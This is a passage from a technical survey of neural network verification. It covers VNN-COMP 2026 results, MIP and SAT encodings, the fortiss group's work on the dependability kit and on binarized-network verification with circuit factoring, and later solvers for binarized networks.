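The yearly VNN-COMP competition gives the best picture of current tools. The organisers run the tools on cloud machines of equal cost, award 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and deduct 150 for a wrong answer. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

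α,β-CROWN follows the same broad plan as the fortiss method: compute bounds, then split into cases. Its bounds are linear functions rather than constants, so they preserve some of the dependence between neurons, and it computes them on a graphics processor. It uses a MIP solver only for smaller networks, with the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues. The runner-up, Vibecheck, also includes MIP solving among its techniques. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

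Three tools solved all 186 problems on the aircraft networks from the Reluplex paper, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Some of these problems had originally taken days or were never solved. Image classifiers remain harder to verify. On two networks with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the problems in a benchmark proposed by its developers. They had left out the images that CROWN, a simpler method on which the tool builds, could already verify. While preparing another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran 60,000 checks on six classifiers trained for provable robustness, and about 5% of the checks were still undecided after 1,000 seconds.

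A verification program with errors can also produce a wrong proof. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output their proofs, which would let another program check them.

The results provide little information about global robustness, because until this year the competition's standard format could not express properties involving two runs of the same network, which questions like Φ_m require. The new version of the format can, and most tool developers have begun to support it.

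MIP also remains the basis of new research on complete verification. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) extends the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues to check several similar images together. Its tool, BaVerLy, analyses the region around each image separately up to a middle layer, then covers all the regions with one MIP. If the joint proof fails, BaVerLy removes the image that may have caused the failure and checks it alone. On average, it was 2.3 times as fast as checking the images one by one. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen chose this approach because global verifiers, including VHAGaR, which Drachsler-Cohen co-developed, do not scale to the networks that local verifiers can handle.

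### What the fortiss group did next

The group next built a broader toolbox, *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018), which combined verification with measures of how well test data cover different driving conditions and a monitor that warns when a network's neurons respond in a pattern never seen in training. The verification part grew out of the bound computation in the resilience paper. Besides intervals, it can use octagons, which limit the sums and differences of pairs of neurons. For the two neurons max(0, a₁ - a₂) and max(0, a₂ - a₁), intervals can only bound each output by 1, whereas an octagon can also bound their sum by 1.

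One of the kit's examples avoids the size problem by verifying only a small part of a larger system. A large network finds vehicles in a camera image and passes up to ten of them to a second network, which selects the one the cruise control should follow. If the image contains eight vehicles, the second network must not select number nine or ten. An engineer can state this rule exactly because the second network's inputs are vehicle positions instead of pixels. The proof doesn't cover mistakes by the first network, such as a missed car.

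Cheng and colleagues report that a proprietary version of the kit helped assess an Audi component for highway manoeuvres at automation level 3, where the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request. They published no verification results for it. They suggested assume-guarantee reasoning, which proves one part of a system correct under stated assumptions about the rest, as a possible way to scale verification.

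The kit could also start its analysis at a chosen layer inside a network. Sahu, Vállez and colleagues attribute this design to "computational limits" in *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (2020). The kit takes a range for each neuron in that layer and checks whether any combination of values within the ranges could lead to a forbidden output. This removes the earlier layers from the problem, but a violation may be a false alarm, because there may be no real image that produces that combination.

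Sahu and colleagues describe two projects from 2019 and 2020, one on detecting eye disease in retinal images and one on detecting pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels. The developers used the kit's other measures to test robustness to noise and to decide whether they could shrink their networks. They did not use formal verification in either project because they did not understand the networks' internal features well enough to write down a property to prove.

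## How can a binarized network be verified as a circuit, and how far did that scale?

The fortiss group's MIP method timed out on a highway predictor with 240 hidden neurons, so the researchers turned to binarized neural networks (BNNs), which have simpler arithmetic. A BNN handles only +1 and -1, so a processor can run it with bit operations alone. Engineers were already interested in BNNs because they use little power, which suits embedded devices. Cheng and colleagues were attracted to them because a BNN is in effect a digital circuit, and chip designers already had good software for proving circuits correct.

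### One neuron as a sum and as a count

The example neuron in the BNN paper has five inputs, including a constant +1 with a weight of -1 that serves as the bias.

| | Bias | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | +1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | |
| Weight | -1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | |
| Product | -1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | 1 |
| XNOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The neuron outputs +1 if the sum of the products is at least 0, and -1 otherwise. Here the sum is 1, so the output is +1.

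A circuit gets the same answer by counting. It represents +1 as 1 and -1 as 0. The product of two signs is +1 exactly when they match, which is also when an XNOR gate outputs 1. The circuit applies XNOR to each signal and its weight, counts the ones and compares the count with a threshold. If c of the n results are ones, the sum is 2c - n (here 2·3 - 5 = 1). This is at least 0 when c is at least n/2, so the threshold for a neuron with five inputs is 3.

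### From a network to a formula

The verification procedure has six steps:

1. Build a circuit module for each neuron.
2. Wire the modules together to form the network.
3. Build a property module, which reads the network's inputs and outputs and returns 1 if the network does what the engineer wants to rule out.
4. Join the network and the property module into one circuit with a single output, which should always be 0. Hardware engineers call this a miter.
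5. Translate the miter into a Boolean formula. The researchers used two existing circuit-design tools, Yosys and ABC.
6. Give the formula to a SAT solver, in their case CryptoMiniSat.

If the solver proves the formula unsatisfiable, no input can trigger the forbidden behaviour. If it finds a satisfying assignment, the assignment contains an input that triggers the behaviour, and the engineer can use that input for debugging or retraining. The translation is exact, so the method is a complete verifier.

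### Counting a shared block only once

This direct translation could not cope with networks that had thousands of inputs and hidden neurons. The researchers reduced the circuit by factoring, which exploits the fact that neurons in the same layer often have identical weights on some of their inputs. Their example layer has three neurons and six inputs (input 0 is the bias, and 0 stands for a weight of -1):

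| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neurons 1 and 2 have the same weights on inputs 0 and 2, so these inputs contribute the same number of ones to both. The two neurons can share a single counter for these inputs, which saves 2 of the layer's 18 weight comparisons. Neurons 2 and 3 agree on inputs 1, 3, 4 and 5, which saves another 4. Neuron 2 then only adds two shared counts. In general, a block of |J| inputs shared by |I| neurons saves (|I| - 1)·|J| comparisons. Blocks must not overlap, or a neuron would count the same input twice.

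The researchers wrote a greedy algorithm to find blocks. It takes one neuron at a time and, for each weight that no block has used yet, finds the block that contains it and saves the most. It then keeps the best of these blocks for the neuron and marks its weights as used. In the example, it would first pick inputs 0, 2 and 3 for neurons 1 and 2, then inputs 1, 4 and 5 for neurons 2 and 3. This saves 6 comparisons, the most that two blocks can save, but three blocks could save 7 by sharing input 3 among all three neurons. Missing the best choice only adds time, because every choice gives an equivalent circuit.

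### How hard the problems are

Cheng and colleagues proved that BNN verification is NP-complete, so binary weights don't make the worst case easy. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick because it only requires running the network. To show hardness, they turned each clause of a Boolean formula into a neuron. The clause "x₃ or not x₅ or x₆" becomes the sum -x₃ + x₅ - x₆ - 2, with +1 for true and -1 for false. If all three parts of the clause are false, the sum is 3 - 2 = 1. If any part is true, the sum is at most 1 - 2 = -1. The neuron therefore outputs -1 exactly when the clause is true, and an input that makes every neuron output -1 satisfies the whole formula.

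(In the published proof, half of the constant -2 comes from an extra input that should be +1. The property says that *if* this input is +1, all neurons output -1, which a solver could satisfy by setting the input to -1. The property needs "and" instead.)

Finding the best factoring is NP-hard, even for a single block. The proof starts from a known hard problem about graphs whose points form two groups, with lines only between the groups. The problem is to choose points from both groups so that each chosen point in one group is connected to every chosen point in the other, with as many lines between them as possible. The proof turns points in one group into neurons, points in the other into inputs, and lines into weights of +1. It also adds one neuron connected to every input, which offsets the "- 1" in the savings formula, so the saving equals the number of lines between the chosen points.

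The same translation shows that the best saving is hard to approximate. If a polynomial-time method could get within any chosen percentage of it, a randomised algorithm could solve SAT problems of size n in 2^(n^ε) steps, for any ε above 0. Few researchers expect such an algorithm to exist.

### What the experiments proved

The researchers tested networks for handwritten digits and German traffic signs on a cloud machine with 18 cores and 250 GB of memory. They asked whether any input can make two classes both score above a threshold, as when a network confidently classifies one image as both a stop sign and a priority road sign. Unlike robustness, which concerns small perturbations, this property covers the whole input space. Each query had a 90-minute limit.

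| Network | Hidden neurons | Threshold | Result | Plain (minutes) | Factored (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 × 100 | 18% | Violation | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Digits | 3 × 100 | 30% | Violation | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Digits | 3 × 100 | 60% | Violation | Time-out | 10.8 |
| Digits | 3 × 100 | 90% | Proof | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Signs | 3 × 500 | 18% | Violation | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Signs | 3 × 500 | 30% | Violation | 10.8 | 4.9 |
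| Signs | 3 × 500 | 40% | Violation | 10.8 | 4.3 |
| Signs | 3 × 500 | 60% | Unknown | Time-out | Time-out |
| Signs | 3 × 500 | 95% | Proof | 31.4 | 41.2 |
| Signs | 3 × 1,000 | 12% to 40% (four queries) | Violation | Out of memory | 9.5 to 9.7 |

Factoring sped up six of the seven queries that the plain encoding could finish, by factors of 2.1 to 2.5. It also solved five that the plain encoding couldn't, including all four on the largest network. But it slowed the longest proof by ten minutes. The researchers suspect that the unsolved query is hard because 60% is close to the point where violations become impossible.

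These times cover only SAT solving, not searching for blocks or building the circuit. The researchers also left ABC's optimisation commands off. Some of these commands might have found shared logic without the greedy algorithm, so the plain encoding may be a weak baseline.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the approach scales to thousands of inputs and neurons, which is true for finding violations. The largest network on which it proved a property had 1,500 hidden neurons, and it is unknown how the method would have performed on a safe property of the network with 3,000.

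The thresholds also make the queries easier than they seem. The paper states properties as counts of ones, so a score of 40% on the largest network should mean that 400 of the 1,000 signals entering the output match the weights of that class. Counting each match as +1 and each mismatch as -1 gives a sum of 2·400 - 1,000 = -200. If two classes both have negative sums, the network is hardly confident about two signs at once.

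The two proofs may also be easy, because they might need only the output layer. A last-layer signal matches both classes or neither if their weights for it are the same, and exactly one class if the weights differ. So if the weights agree on a fraction s of the signals, the two scores add up to at most 100% + s. Both can reach 90% only if s is at least 80%, and two classes that the network has to tell apart are unlikely to have such similar weights. The researchers don't report the weights, but anyone with the network could check this quickly.

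### A second encoding, published weeks earlier

Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues also translated BNNs into SAT in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (AAAI 2018). Their preprint appeared in September 2017, a few weeks before the fortiss one.

They focused on encoding each neuron compactly, using a sequential counter. Its variable r(i, j) is true if at least j of the first i inputs match their weights. This happens if at least j of the first i - 1 inputs match, or if at least j - 1 of them match and input i does too. For the five-input neuron above, the running count is 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, so r(5, 3) is true and the neuron outputs +1.

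Their encoding also handles batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each neuron's sum by amounts learned in training. Only the sign of the result matters, so batch normalisation just changes the threshold. In one of their examples, a neuron with several decimal parameters reduces to the condition x₁ - x₂ ≥ -1. The fortiss encoding always sets the threshold at half the inputs, but factoring would still work with other thresholds because neurons can share a count and compare it with different numbers.

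Narodytska and colleagues tested local robustness on digit networks with 500 hidden neurons. The SAT formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. With a limit of five minutes per image, their basic SAT method settled 180 of 200 ordinary digits when each pixel could change by one brightness level, while an integer-programming baseline settled 130. On digits with photographic backgrounds, the SAT method proved 138 of 200 images robust to a change of one level, but only 3 to a change of five. The networks were smaller than the fortiss traffic-sign networks, but the properties were more useful and many of the results were proofs.

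Narodytska and colleagues cite the first version of the fortiss paper. They describe its encoding as independent work and mention a search guided by counterexamples, which the final version doesn't contain. Cheng and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, because theirs saves work between neurons and the other saves work within each neuron. Narodytska's group seems to have agreed, since they listed sharing variables between neurons' counters as a promising next step.

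### Solvers that count for themselves

Both groups had to encode counting as logic gates or clauses, which produced huge formulas. According to *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024), such encodings can handle only small and medium-size networks.

The main advance was a modified SAT solver, MiniSatCS, which Jia and Rinard (2020) introduced in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*. It treats each neuron as a single constraint and keeps a running tally of its matches. If a neuron needs 3 matches out of 5 to output 1, the solver sets the output to 1 once three matches are known. If the output must be 1 and two inputs already fail to match, the solver makes the other three match. This made verification more than a hundred times faster than with an unmodified SAT solver.

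Jia and Rinard also trained networks to be easy to verify. Earlier methods had set many weights to zero, but mostly in the later layers. When Jia and Rinard spread the zeros evenly across the layers, the average verification time on a small digit network fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, with almost the same accuracy. Their larger digit network has about 48,000 binarized neurons, going by its layer sizes, and verification took about a tenth of a second per image. Like Narodytska's group, they checked only small regions around given images, whereas the fortiss queries covered every possible input.

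Jia and Rinard report that their system verifies binarized networks 338 to 2,441 times faster than exact verification of real-valued networks with the same architecture, though they took the times for the real-valued networks from another paper. Binarization also lowers accuracy. On small colour photographs with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, their better binarized network was provably right on 30% of test images, compared with 46% for the better real-valued one. However, the proofs for binarized networks are exact, while verifiers for real-valued networks usually ignore rounding errors. In separate work, Jia and Rinard constructed adversarial inputs for networks that such a verifier had declared robust.

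Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, added counting constraints to CryptoMiniSat, the solver that fortiss had used. Their version also writes out a proof for a second program to check, and they formally verified that checker. The solver finished all 125 unsatisfiable robustness queries, and the checker confirmed 124 of the results. A leading clause-based solver finished only 77. Yang and colleagues also found their solver about twice as fast as MiniSatCS. The proofs exposed a bug in their solver that would have been hard to catch with ordinary testing.

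Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) applied MIP to BNNs in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, in effect combining the two fortiss ideas. They report times of about 0.2 seconds per digit image, against 5 to 7 seconds for real-valued networks. However, their times for the real-valued networks are identical to those Jia and Rinard copied from the earlier paper, so the two sets of times probably come from different machines.

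Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, faced the same weak big-M bounds as the fortiss resilience method. They search the network layer by layer for neurons whose output is fixed and for pairs that cannot take certain combinations of values, such as both being 1. On their largest network, with 1,100 hidden neurons, this raised the average disturbance they could prove harmless from 2.17 to 3.88, measured in the 1-norm that fortiss used for Φ_m. They also used one program to select the rival class, whereas earlier BNN work solved a separate program for each rival. The resilience paper had already used 0/1 variables to select rivals, but for ordinary networks.

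Kim and Luedtke cite neither fortiss paper. Yang and colleagues don't cite the BNN paper, even though they extend the same solver, and Lazarus and Kochenderfer credit the SAT approach to Narodytska's group. Jia and Rinard cite both fortiss papers and mention that the BNN paper exploits structure between neurons or layers. The neglect is understandable, because almost all the later work concerns local robustness, which Narodytska's group tested and fortiss did not.

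### Does factoring still help?

Factoring makes a counting circuit smaller, but a solver like MiniSatCS doesn't use one. Sharing counts between neurons might save a few updates, but the solver would need extra variables to represent the shared counts and would still have to compare each neuron's total with its threshold.

Training for sparsity also removes most of the opportunity for factoring. In a dense layer with 784 inputs, two unrelated neurons have the same weight on about 392 of them. If 90% of the weights are zero, the two neurons share only about 8 inputs and have the same weight on about 4 of them. Factoring could still reduce the computation needed to run BNNs, as Cheng and colleagues suggested, because the hardware has to do the counting in any case.

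The observation behind factoring, that neurons with similar weights constrain each other, may still be useful. In the example layer, neurons 2 and 3 agree on four inputs and have opposite weights on the other two. Each outputs -1 if it has at most 2 matches. If both output -1, either neuron alone implies only that at most 2 of the four shared inputs match. Together, though, the neurons have at most 4 matches, and 2 of these come from the other two inputs, since each of those matches exactly one neuron. At most 2 matches remain for the shared inputs, and each shared match counts once for each neuron, so at most one shared input can match. A solver that keeps a separate tally for each neuron would not derive this bound directly.

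*Neuron Pairs in Binarized Neural Networks Robustness Verification via Integer Linear Programming* (Lubczyk and Neto, 2024) studies this kind of relation by deriving linear constraints on the joint behaviour of two neurons in the same layer. Its reference list includes the fortiss preprint. The constraints tightened the relaxed problem somewhat, but Kim and Luedtke apparently found no significant gain in the ability to verify networks (their sentence seems to be missing a "not"). With Kim and Luedtke's own pair constraints, the method solved 431 of 445 queries within an hour, compared with 388 when it only fixed single neurons. They find these constraints by solving a small integer program for each candidate pair and using what they have already proved about the previous layer, which reveals more than similar weights alone would.
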